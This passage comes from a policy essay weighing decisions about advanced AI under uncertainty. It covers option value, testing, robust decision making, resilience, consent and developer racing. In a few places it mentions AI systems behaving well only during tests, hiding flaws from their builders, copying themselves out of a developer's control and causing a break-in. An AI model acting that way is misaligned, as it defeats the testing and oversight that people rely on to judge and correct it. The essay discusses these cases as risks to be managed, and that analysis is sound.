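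| Decision | Cost if it is wrong | How a country could reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't sign, and keep developing AI | Human extinction | Sign later |
| Sign, and halt | The country forgoes economic, military, political, scientific and medical benefits, and may fall behind countries that don't comply | Withdraw and resume development |

The first error is far worse, but the list doesn't show how likely either one is. Someone who looked only at the sizes of the errors would be using maximin again. Signing later is also a less reliable remedy than it looks, because the chance to sign may run out. The MIRI draft says that its proposal would be technically sufficient today, but that advances in AI would make it less effective. It also acknowledges that the political will for the proposal doesn't exist yet.

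Barrett and colleagues identify two further claims that a government would have to accept before signing: that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe, and that countries must adopt it now. They find that the book argues for these two claims far less fully than for the danger. Its framing also leaves out safer ways of training AI, as well as disasters that weaker AI could cause if people used it maliciously or if it eroded institutions. So even if all four claims about superintelligence are true, the case for this treaty needs more support.

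### What is waiting worth?

Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value." When one choice is permanent, another can be changed later, and useful information may arrive in the meantime, the changeable choice has a value that a simple comparison of outcomes leaves out. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein recommends a form of precaution based on this idea. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should be willing to pay to keep the option of preventing it later.

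In the running example, with p at 30%, proceeding is worth 70 and halting is worth 50. Suppose the builders can test the system before launch. The test never fails a safe system, and the builders halt if it finds a danger. A perfect test gives 100 in the 70% of cases that are easy and 50 in the 30% that are hard, for an expected value of 85. The table shows the results for weaker tests, and for a testing delay that lowers the value by 5 points.

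| Test | Expected value | After the cost of delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No test | 70 | No delay |
| Catches every hard case | 85 | 80 |
| Catches 60% of hard cases | 79 | 74 |
| Catches 20% of hard cases | 73 | 68 |
| Any test, if the builders ignore the result | 70 | 65 |

The delay is worthwhile for the first two tests but not for the third. A test has to catch at least a third of hard cases to justify the delay. The dispute over how much researchers can learn from weaker systems matters most here. A test might catch most dangers if Christiano is right, but very few if Yudkowsky is right or if systems behave well only while people are testing them, as could happen in Bostrom's model with safety tests.

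False alarms reduce the value of testing too. If a test catches every hard case but also rejects 30% of safe systems, its expected value is 74.5, or 69.5 after the delay, which is slightly worse than not testing. Testing is also less valuable when the danger is small. If p is below 10%, even a perfect test isn't worth the 5 points lost to the delay.

A test is worth nothing if nobody will act on the result, and the time spent on it is lost. A company that has promised investors a launch date, or fears that a rival will launch first, may go ahead whatever the result. The original delay option has a similar weakness, because its builders launch even if the safety work has failed. If they could recognise the failure and halt, delay would be worth 65 in the hard state (half of 80 plus half of 50) instead of 40. When p is 30%, the expected value of delay would rise from 68 to 75.5, which is better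 than proceeding.

### Learning while a technology spreads

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become. A sector should switch when

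gain from switching now > μ × λ × η × loss after a disaster

Here μ is the current probability that the technology will prove disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if there is going to be one, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back.

Every year without a disaster lowers μ, the probability that the new technology can cause one. In the numerical example, μ starts at 20%, and a disaster, if possible, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years.

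It takes almost 60 years if the new technology grows by 3.8%. Faster growth makes a disaster more damaging. It also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of it. Faster growth therefore favours slower adoption when the damage in a sector would exceed what the technology produces there, but faster adoption when the damage is smaller. In either case, private companies would switch too early if they bore only part of the damage.

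The example assumes that the two technologies start out equally productive, so waiting sacrifices little output at first. The formula implies that no sector should switch for about 18 years in the slower case and 9 years in the faster one. The model also works only if growth stays below the discount rate, which is 4% here. The forecasting panel expected faster growth than that in rich economies with rapid AI progress. Finally, the model assumes that people survive a disaster and can abandon the technology in many sectors. That assumption fits disinformation or mass unemployment well, and perhaps the early stages of disempowerment, but not extinction.

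Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that their conclusion can reverse if people learn only through use. Suppose an AI system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two equally important periods, but may also do damage of 3 in each. Without learning, the system is worth using only if the chance of damage is below 1/3. If full use in the first period reveals any damage and people can then stop, they lose 2 overall if the system is harmful and gain 2 if it is safe, so it is worth using if the chance of damage is below 1/2.

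If they can't stop, full use from the start is best only up to 20%. At 30%, they should begin at a little under 60% of full use. Gans's argument is persuasive for AI tutors or customer service, where people can observe the harm and change course. It gives no reason to launch a system that might cause extinction, because nobody would survive to apply what was learned.

### When waiting is itself irreversible

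Waiting preserves the option to build AI later, but people who die in the meantime lose its benefits permanently. For someone who counts only people alive today and accepts Bostrom's lifespans, halting is worth only about 3 points. If p is 30%, a perfect test followed by a permanent halt therefore adds just 0.9 points, while a year of testing loses about 0.5.

The same test would be worth far more if it led to repairs. Suppose that after a failed test, the builders spend ten years on safety work, which finds a fix half the time. On these figures, a delayed success is worth 93, so each case in which the test detects a danger is worth about 46 on average instead of 3. A perfect test then adds about 14 points, and one that catches 20% of hard cases adds almost 3.

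A country or company may also lose a lead that it can't regain. Suppose a developer pauses to run the test that catches 60% of hard cases, and a rival may launch an untested system during the pause. If the rival's system is exactly as risky, the pause is worth the 5 points it loses only if the chance of being overtaken is below about 44%. If the rival is more careless and its system carries a 40% risk of extinction, that chance must be below about 21%. A developer who is far ahead can therefore wait much more easily than one in a close race, where waiting may require an agreement that also binds the rival.

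Restrictions can also outlast the reasons for them. Suppose a halt gives researchers a 50% chance of finding out whether AI is easy to make safe, and that if they find it is, society lifts the halt and builds AI, an outcome worth 80. With p at 30%, this temporary halt is worth 60.5, compared with 50 for a permanent one. With p at 50%, the permanent halt only equals proceeding, while the temporary one is 7.5 points better. Bostrom's worry that a temporary ban might become permanent is therefore an objection to how a halt is designed as well as to halting itself. But if countries can easily leave a treaty, each has less assurance that its rivals have stopped.

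## Which policies work in both good and bad futures?

Nobody can be sure in advance how much a halt or a safety test would reveal, and estimates of the probability of catastrophe are unreliable. Some analysts therefore look for policies that do acceptably well in many possible futures, even if they aren't the best in any of them.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, the best-known method for finding such policies, grew out of arguments at RAND in the 1980s about how to use military simulations whose predictions nobody trusted. It has five steps:

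1. Analysts list the policies, the uncertainties and the measures of success, and choose a model that links them.
2. They simulate each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. They look for what the futures in which a policy fails have in common.
4. They revise the policy to deal with those failures, often by adding a warning sign to watch for and an action to take if it appears.
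5. They compare the remaining policies, and usually favour one that comes close to the best result in as many futures as possible.

In the running example, suppose p could be 10%, 50% or 90%, a world without advanced AI could be worth 20, 50 or 90, and safety work could find a fix in 20%, 50% or 80% of hard cases. An option is acceptable if its expected value is within 20 points of the best option's. Proceeding is acceptable in 14 of the 27 combinations, halting in 15 and delaying in 21.

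In all six combinations where delay fails, p is at least 50%, and in five of them a world without advanced AI is worth 90. The builders give up that world by launching even if they find no fix. If they instead halt when they find no fix, delay is acceptable in all 27 combinations and never falls more than 15 points short of the best option.

That result assumes that the builders can tell when the safety work has failed and will then stop. If the AI system hides its flaws from them, the revised delay is no better than the original. The method can find a policy's weaknesses only in the futures that somebody thought to include.

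### Planning for the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in the United States. In 2010 seven states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the river's big dams, began to study how to meet demand until 2060. Scientists expect the river to become drier, but as the bureau explains, they don't agree on how likely any particular future flow is.

The analysts created 23,508 futures by combining estimates of the river's flow with six scenarios for demand and two for how managers operate the river. The flow estimates came from historical records, evidence of ancient climates and climate models. For each future, a computer model simulated the river and 12 of its reservoirs month by month. One measure of success was whether the water level in Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, stayed above 1,000 feet.

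The existing policy tended to fail if the long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and the flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The states then tested four packages of measures, including desalination, wastewater reuse and conservation. In the simulation, managers introduced the measures one at a time when lake levels or recent flows fell below set limits.

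In the futures where supply declined, two packages left the fewest years with a critically low Lake Mead, and they cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package limited to measures that most of the parties accepted was cheaper but less protective. The states went ahead with the measures they were least likely to regret, but in many of the driest futures no package was enough.

The Bureau of Reclamation still works this way. Its *Appendix F. Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) evaluates new plans for the river by how well they perform across a broad range of flows and by the conditions in which they fail. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* reports that some experts think the flow estimates leave out the water shortages that climate change will bring. Despite this analysis, the parties had reached no consensus on long-term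 operations by July, according to the bureau's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026).

### Could this work for AI?

Several writers have proposed using the method for AI. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* recommends generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that work in almost all of them. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) wants AI companies to apply the same thinking to their safety policies. But in April 2026 Ziosi and colleagues reviewed AI risk management and found the method's suitability for the most capable AI systems "largely untested".

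One reason is that nobody has a trusted simulation of advanced AI. The Colorado model describes real reservoirs, and hydrologists have long records to check it against. Carpenter and colleagues argue that for advanced AI we can't even list all the relevant events. Supporters of robust decision making answer that a model only has to show what follows from each set of assumptions, not predict the future. That is fair, but the model must still be right about what a policy does under those assumptions. An analyst who simulates a treaty has to assume how many countries would cheat, and the result may reflect little more than that assumption.

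The other reason is that companies, attackers and AI systems may look for ways around a policy, which a river doesn't do. Companies can design systems that stay just below a regulatory threshold, and attackers can choose an unguarded route. Some AI models also behave differently during tests, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) points out. Analysts can simulate some of these reactions. Models of climate policy, for example, include firms that respond to taxes and subsidies, but an opponent more capable than the analysts is much harder to simulate.

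Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry", which needs no simulation. A public authority would publish scenarios, such as an AI model that copies itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act and what they would do. The authority could then find gaps and conflicts between the plans before a crisis. This seems the more practical way to start, because participants only have to write down their intentions. Companies may resist even that, since vague plans leave them more freedom.

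### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to adopt AI slowly, propose a different approach in their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They ask governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself and to rely mainly on resilience to deal with catastrophic risks. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

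CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a die to explain the kind of uncertainty that research can reduce. Suppose we have seen three sides, and only one of them has a star. The chance of rolling a star is then at least 1/6 and at most 4/6, and looking at another side would narrow the range. For AI, the equivalent of looking at another side might be requiring companies to disclose more about their systems, auditing those systems, and protecting outside researchers from lawsuits when they test them in good faith.

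Research of this kind is most useful when it could change a decision. In the running example, evidence that narrows the range for p to 20–40% would not settle the choice, because the threshold of 1/3 lies inside that range.

Resilience is the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Kapoor and Narayanan gave examples in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, published in May 2026. When the internet made new kinds of attack possible, software companies paid people to report flaws, improved their testing and repaired their products faster, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Programs that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been free to download for years and became mainly a tool for defenders. Against biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and tracking who obtains dangerous materials.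 These defences help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

They contrast resilience with "extraordinary" interventions, and list three features that make an intervention more extraordinary:

- It restricts people because of harms that someone expects, rather than harms that have already happened, especially if a less restrictive remedy exists.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
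- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification should be. A treaty halt clearly has the first two, but it can avoid the third if legislatures debate and ratify it. DNA screening has the second to a small degree, because it burdens laboratories that have done nothing wrong.

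Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restricting access would achieve much. Making a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would delay access by months at most. To delay it longer, governments would have to license models, control what researchers publish and perhaps restrict where they can work. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could still make these controls ineffective, and it would do the most damage in a society that had neglected its other defences.

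This is a strong argument against relying on secrecy or limited access to prevent misuse. But a few months can matter if defenders use them to repair their systems, and the authors agree that testing models before release could give defenders that time. The argument is weaker against an agreement to halt training. If the leading developers stopped, competitors a few months behind would soon catch up, but they would not go further if the agreement bound them too. Governments might not be able to enforce such an agreement, however, and cheaper training would make enforcement harder.

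### What if nobody can recover?

A society can recover from a disaster only if some of its members survive and still control what happens next. Backups let a hospital restore its records after a cyberattack, but they can't help after extinction. In the running example, resilience can make a failure less likely to end in extinction, but it can't raise the value of extinction above 0. Mengesha wants much more investment in responding to failures but accepts that prevention is the better investment against existential risk. The Federation of American Scientists also warns that resilience should not become an excuse for neglecting preventable risks.

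Some of the same defences would still help against a hostile AI system. Secure computers are harder for anyone to take over, and a DNA company that screens orders could refuse an AI system's order as well as a terrorist's. Resilience would also help against the slow catastrophe that Kasirzadeh describes, in which accumulated damage leaves society unable to survive a further shock. It offers much less protection against a superintelligence, which could search for weaknesses that no human had noticed.

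This gap doesn't trouble Narayanan and Kapoor, because they consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. Their policy looks robust partly because they exclude the future in which it would fail. Critics of the Colorado plan make a similar complaint about the driest futures.

### Acting across rival views of AI

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also published by RAND, Jackson (2026) argues for resilience in the futures between abundance and extinction. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which are bound to happen in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. If companies connect AI agents to such systems, expensive failures may become routine. A country that builds advanced AI first could then gain less overall than a slower rival that handles accidents better.

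This gives governments and companies a selfish reason to invest in safety, even if they never think about extinction. However, Jackson's argument depends on the benefits and costs adding up over time, so that a country that falls behind can catch up. We can infer little from it about a single failure that ends the competition.

The Federation of American Scientists sorts a wider range of opinion into three camps. One considers AI a "mirage" that investors and companies have oversold, another considers it a normal technology, and the third expects increasingly autonomous systems that might escape human control. All three have reasons to support better testing, more openness about what AI systems can do, and government staff who understand them. For example, people who think AI is mostly hype want tests to expose false claims, and those who fear a takeover want them to reveal dangerous abilities.

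The report suggests asking what evidence would count for or against a proposal, and whether that evidence would arrive before the risks or benefits become irreversible. The second question is especially useful because a sceptic and a worried researcher might agree on what would change their minds, but if evidence of a takeover would arrive only during the takeover, agreeing to wait for it in effect means accepting the sceptic's policy.

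### Comparing the measures

The table compares six measures by what each would cost if AI proves benign and what it might prevent if AI proves dangerous.

| Measure | Cost if AI proves benign | What it might prevent if AI proves dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reporting | Paperwork and some loss of confidentiality | Repeats of earlier accidents |
| Outside evaluation | Staff time, security risks and perhaps a later release | The release of systems with detectable dangers |
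| Biosecurity screening | Small costs and delays for laboratories | Engineered pandemics, whoever plans them |
| Alignment research | Money, researchers and computing power | Takeover, if the research succeeds |
| Capability thresholds that trigger a pause | Little before a threshold, then delayed benefits and perhaps a lost lead | The development of systems that nobody can yet control |
| Treaty halt | All the benefits of more advanced AI while it lasts, plus intrusive enforcement | Superintelligence, if countries comply |

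The first four are fairly cheap in either future, but they may not be effective. Ziosi and colleagues report that the main databases of AI incidents are voluntary and can't easily share information. Developers often choose and pay their own evaluators, and tests that examine only a system's outputs miss some risks. Incident reporting can't help with a first failure that kills everyone, and DNA screening can't help with a takeover that doesn't use biology.

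Even so, a measure that sacrifices little value doesn't have to work very often to be worthwhile. Suppose a measure takes a few points off the value of a successful future in the running example but has some chance of turning a hard case into a success. The next table shows how high that chance must be for proceeding with the measure to be better than proceeding without it.

| Cost of the measure | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% |
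| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 points (a cheap measure) | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.4 points (a six-month pause) | 40% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 20 points (the original delay) | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile | 25% |

The estimated loss from the six-month pause includes only losses to people alive today. On that basis, a year's delay means a loss of about 0.8 points at the actual death rate.

Someone who puts p at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% should both accept the measure that sacrifices least, if it works in at least 1% of hard cases. They will probably disagree about the pause, which would have to prevent 40% of failures to be worthwhile at a p of 1%. They can't both accept the 20-point delay, because it isn't worthwhile at any p below 20%, even if it always works. A permanent halt still beats proceeding only if p is above 50%.

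Pausing only when AI reaches a set threshold is more restrictive than the mildest measures but less restrictive than a halt. If AI progress stalls before the threshold, the pause never happens. People who think AI is overhyped should therefore have little objection to a high threshold, since they don't expect any system to cross it. The pause would do harm mainly if AI becomes very powerful and turns out to be safe. Most of the dispute is about how likely that future is and how much people would lose by reaching it later.

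Thresholds also have practical problems. American aviation rules limit risk directly, stating that failures that prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies instead mostly use a system's capabilities as a stand-in for its risk, as Ziosi and colleagues explain, and often leave no safety margin for errors in their tests. A threshold set too low would stop harmless systems and lose public support, while one set too high would let dangerous systems through. Competition also makes it harder to keep a promise to pause. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy lets the company lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them.

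Governments could prepare for a pause without starting one, by agreeing on thresholds and learning how to check that companies comply. This would preserve the option of pausing, which people who fear an AI takeover might otherwise lose. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that powers created for one danger will keep expanding, and ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop. A published threshold, with an expiry date and a list of powers governments may not use, would partly address their concerns. Governments would still have to monitor developers to some extent before anyone knows whether their systems are dangerous, which is a real drawback if AI proves benign.

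## Who may accept the risk on behalf of others?

Whoever sets a pause threshold decides for everybody. This problem does not arise in the economic and timing models, which have a single planner who adds up everyone's gains and losses and controls when AI arrives. In reality, people have different stakes, nobody has asked most of them what they want, and several companies are competing to build the technology.

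### People with more to gain and people with more to lose

Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should generally want superintelligence sooner than healthy, comfortable people should, because they have less to lose and many of them will die before a later, safer launch.

His timing rule shows how much they can differ. Suppose safety work removes about a tenth of the remaining risk each year. A patient with a 30% chance of dying this year gains by waiting only while the risk from AI is above about 75%. For an elderly person with a 5% chance of dying, the threshold is about 33%. For a young adult with a 0.1% chance, it is about 0.3%, though it will rise with age. If the risk is 25%, the patient and the elderly person should want to launch today, while the young adult should want to wait.

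Wealth has a similar effect in Jones's first model. With growth of 10% a year and curvature 2, someone who consumes as much as the average American would start using the AI if the yearly risk of extinction were below 1.7%. The limit is 4% for someone who consumes half as much and 0.8% for someone who consumes twice as much. At a risk of 1% a year, only the richest of the three would refuse.

That comparison assumes that everyone's consumption grows equally fast. If the poorest person's grew by only 2% a year, their limit would fall from 4% to 0.8%. The formula also fails for the very poor. It gives life a negative value below a seventh of average American consumption, which implies that extinction would benefit people this poor, who plainly don't see it that way.

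Governments often give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off. Bostrom thinks this would usually favour launching advanced AI earlier, but the effect depends on who counts as worst-off. If it is the people with the fewest years left, the old get priority, which favours an earlier launch. But if someone who reaches about 70 has already had a full life, the young have far more to lose, and the launch should come later.

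Bostrom rejects the idea of a full life, partly because old people don't behave as if it were true. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. This is good evidence that they value staying alive. Their reluctance to trade time for much better health also counts somewhat against Bostrom's claim that people in poor health should accept a higher risk of death.

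### Consent

People may take risks for themselves that they may not impose on others. A dying patient can try an experimental drug without endangering anyone else, but launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, not only volunteers. Even if a launch raised everyone's life expectancy, it would expose many people to a danger they would have refused.

Supporters of speed reply that delay also imposes deaths on people who never agreed to it, perhaps as many as 62 million a year. Consent therefore can't mean unanimous agreement, because one objector could then block a launch and another could block an enforced pause, and no policy would be permissible.

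The two cases still differ because people who survive a delay can change the policy or vote out the government responsible. A failed launch kills everyone, including the people who wanted to wait, so nobody is left to hold the decision-makers to account.

Societies already impose small risks on people who haven't agreed to them, usually within set limits. In the British nuclear industry, as Ziosi and colleagues report, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 1 in 2,600 a year, nearly four times the upper limit. The superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is between the two limits.

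Advanced AI could help cure cancer, which a nuclear power station can't do, and that is a fair reason to tolerate more risk from AI. But doctors may expose patients to large risks mainly because each patient can refuse, and people can't individually refuse the risk of extinction or disempowerment by AI.

### Should experts or citizens decide?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that humanity must decide democratically which risks to take. They criticise the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk, which combines strong longtermism with total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total well-being, and transhumanism, which sees value in people becoming something more than human. Few people hold all three views. In a survey the paper cites, only 23.6% of philosophers judged actions purely by their consequences, and utilitarians are only some of those.

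Cremer and Kemp say that the field of existential risk has billionaire donors and that its advice has reached the United Nations and the British government. They therefore reject the defence that its scholars are exploring ideas and don't have to be representative. They want citizens' assemblies to debate proposals for reducing existential risk, and ordinary citizens to approve them.

They argue partly that everyone will bear the consequences. They also cite mathematical work suggesting that a diverse group can solve problems better than a group of individually more able people. And they expect voters to block extreme plans, because voters would be among the victims. They point out that democracies prevent famines and that the public shows little support for using nuclear weapons.

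Critics complain that the public is too cautious, as Cremer and Kemp acknowledge in the cases of nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. With AI, excessive caution could lead to avoidable deaths. The public is also a poor source of probabilities. Its forecasts in the 2022 tournament were much less accurate than the experts', and its estimates of the risk of extinction varied enormously with the wording of the question. The mathematical result about diverse groups doesn't help much, because it assumes that people can recognise a better answer once somebody finds it, and nobody can yet do that for a forecast of extinction.

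These are good reasons not to put the value of p to a vote, but much weaker reasons to let experts choose everything else. Knowing how AI works does not make anyone an authority on how good a world without advanced AI is, or how bad a comfortable loss of control would be, and in the running example those values matter as much as p. Cremer and Kemp themselves want researchers to separate the study of risks from the ethics of extinction as far as possible. Experts could then supply a range of probabilities, and citizens could decide how much risk the benefits justify.

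A vote in the United States would not fully solve the problem of consent. Children and future generations can't vote, and Americans would be deciding for everyone although they are only about 4% of the world's population. A majority of healthy people could also outvote patients whose lives depend on an early launch of advanced AI.

A worldwide vote might not favour caution either. Most people consume less than half the American average, so by Jones's reasoning many of them should accept more risk than Americans do. Americans are less hopeful about AI than the experts on the forecasting panel.

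Cremer and Kemp also fear that governments will use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers. Nuclear weapons, for example, led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch an attack that could kill tens of millions. The warning is serious, but it creates a difficulty for them because they also ask why researchers so rarely consider stopping dangerous technologies. A ban on advanced AI would need some of the monitoring they distrust.

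### Why two developers take more risk than either wants

A single planner can wait whenever waiting is best, but a company with a rival may lose out by waiting. Suppose two companies can each be careful or race. The risk of extinction is 10% if both are careful, 25% if one races and 40% if both race. Each company values extinction at 0, and success at 100 if it finishes first or 60 if its rival does. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first.

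| Expected value for one company | Rival is careful | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Be careful | 72 | 45 |
| Race | 75 | 48 |

The two companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each expects 3 more points from racing than from being careful, whatever its rival does, so both race. Each then expects 48 points instead of the 72 it would expect if both were careful, and everyone else faces a 40% risk instead of a 10% one.

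One company's restraint can reduce the risk even if the others don't stop. In this example, it would cut the risk from 40% to 25%, and anyone who didn't care which company won would welcome that. The company races anyway because restraint would leave it 3 points worse off. It can truthfully say, "If we stop, the others won't," but its restraint would achieve nothing only if the rival were just as dangerous without competition, and outsiders should check whether that is true.

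A small change can be enough to end this race. If racing carries a penalty of more than 3 points, being careful is the better choice for both companies. Sharing the benefits can also end it. If finishing second were worth 80 instead of 60, two careful companies would expect 81 each, and a company that raced against a careful rival would still get only 75.

Agreement is harder to reach when a company is confident that the risks are low. A company that believes all three risks are only a tenth as high expects to gain about 18 points by racing, so a penalty of 3 points won't stop it. The most optimistic developer can therefore do the most to raise the risk for everyone.

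The example may explain why companies that keep racing also ask for common limits. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised a proposal by the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development.

Countries face the same temptation. Bostrom warns that some parties to an international pause might cheat through secret programmes, or that accusations of cheating might start a conflict. He thinks a narrower deal might be possible if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced. Both countries could then suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors could check that their largest AI centres were idle.

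Rivalry also affects how companies measure risk. According to Ziosi and colleagues, many developers ask how much risk a new model adds to a baseline, which is sometimes a competitor's model. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each model is 10% riskier than the other company's last one, the most that either company's rule allows. After 20 releases the risk is almost seven times as high, although neither company has broken its rule.

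### How companies decide now

In American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas AI developers mostly set their own limits. Ziosi and colleagues report that Meta's safety framework includes assessments of both risks and benefits, and that Anthropic's explicitly weighs the two when setting standards for release. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to such uncertain decisions, partly because effects on the public are hard to count. Developers also tend to judge each risk separately, without explaining how they decide whether the total risk is acceptable. European rules require companies to give their reasons for releasing a model.

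Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, makes its case through a series of claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely. The contents list in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, includes a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a leading AI company. Anthropic is thus assessing both the dangers and the benefits of its own work, and it has a financial interest in both assessments.

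Outsiders have checked some of this. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed Anthropic's case on misalignment for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They call their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They agreed to do it before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and did not have the access to information that the announcement describes. Such a review can test the report's reasoning, but can hardly test whether its evidence is complete. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, though it removed nothing.

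METR had much better access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The public can't check that judgement properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, in order to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, since faster rivals could make everyone less safe. But citizens then lack the evidence they would need to weigh the risk for themselves, because of competition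 between developers.

Even the people who see the evidence disagree. Mills, citing more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe anyone can safely release the companies' strongest models. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Some fear that executives will choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it may hold back even when doing so hurts its own interests.

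The proposal to keep the strongest models inside the companies would restrict the benefits much more than the danger. Unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so people can be harmed by a system they cannot use. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Ziosi and colleagues add that outsiders know little about how developers decide to use a model internally, and that some researchers think companies may have hardly any formal rules for it. A company could therefore accept a risk on everyone's behalf without telling anyone.
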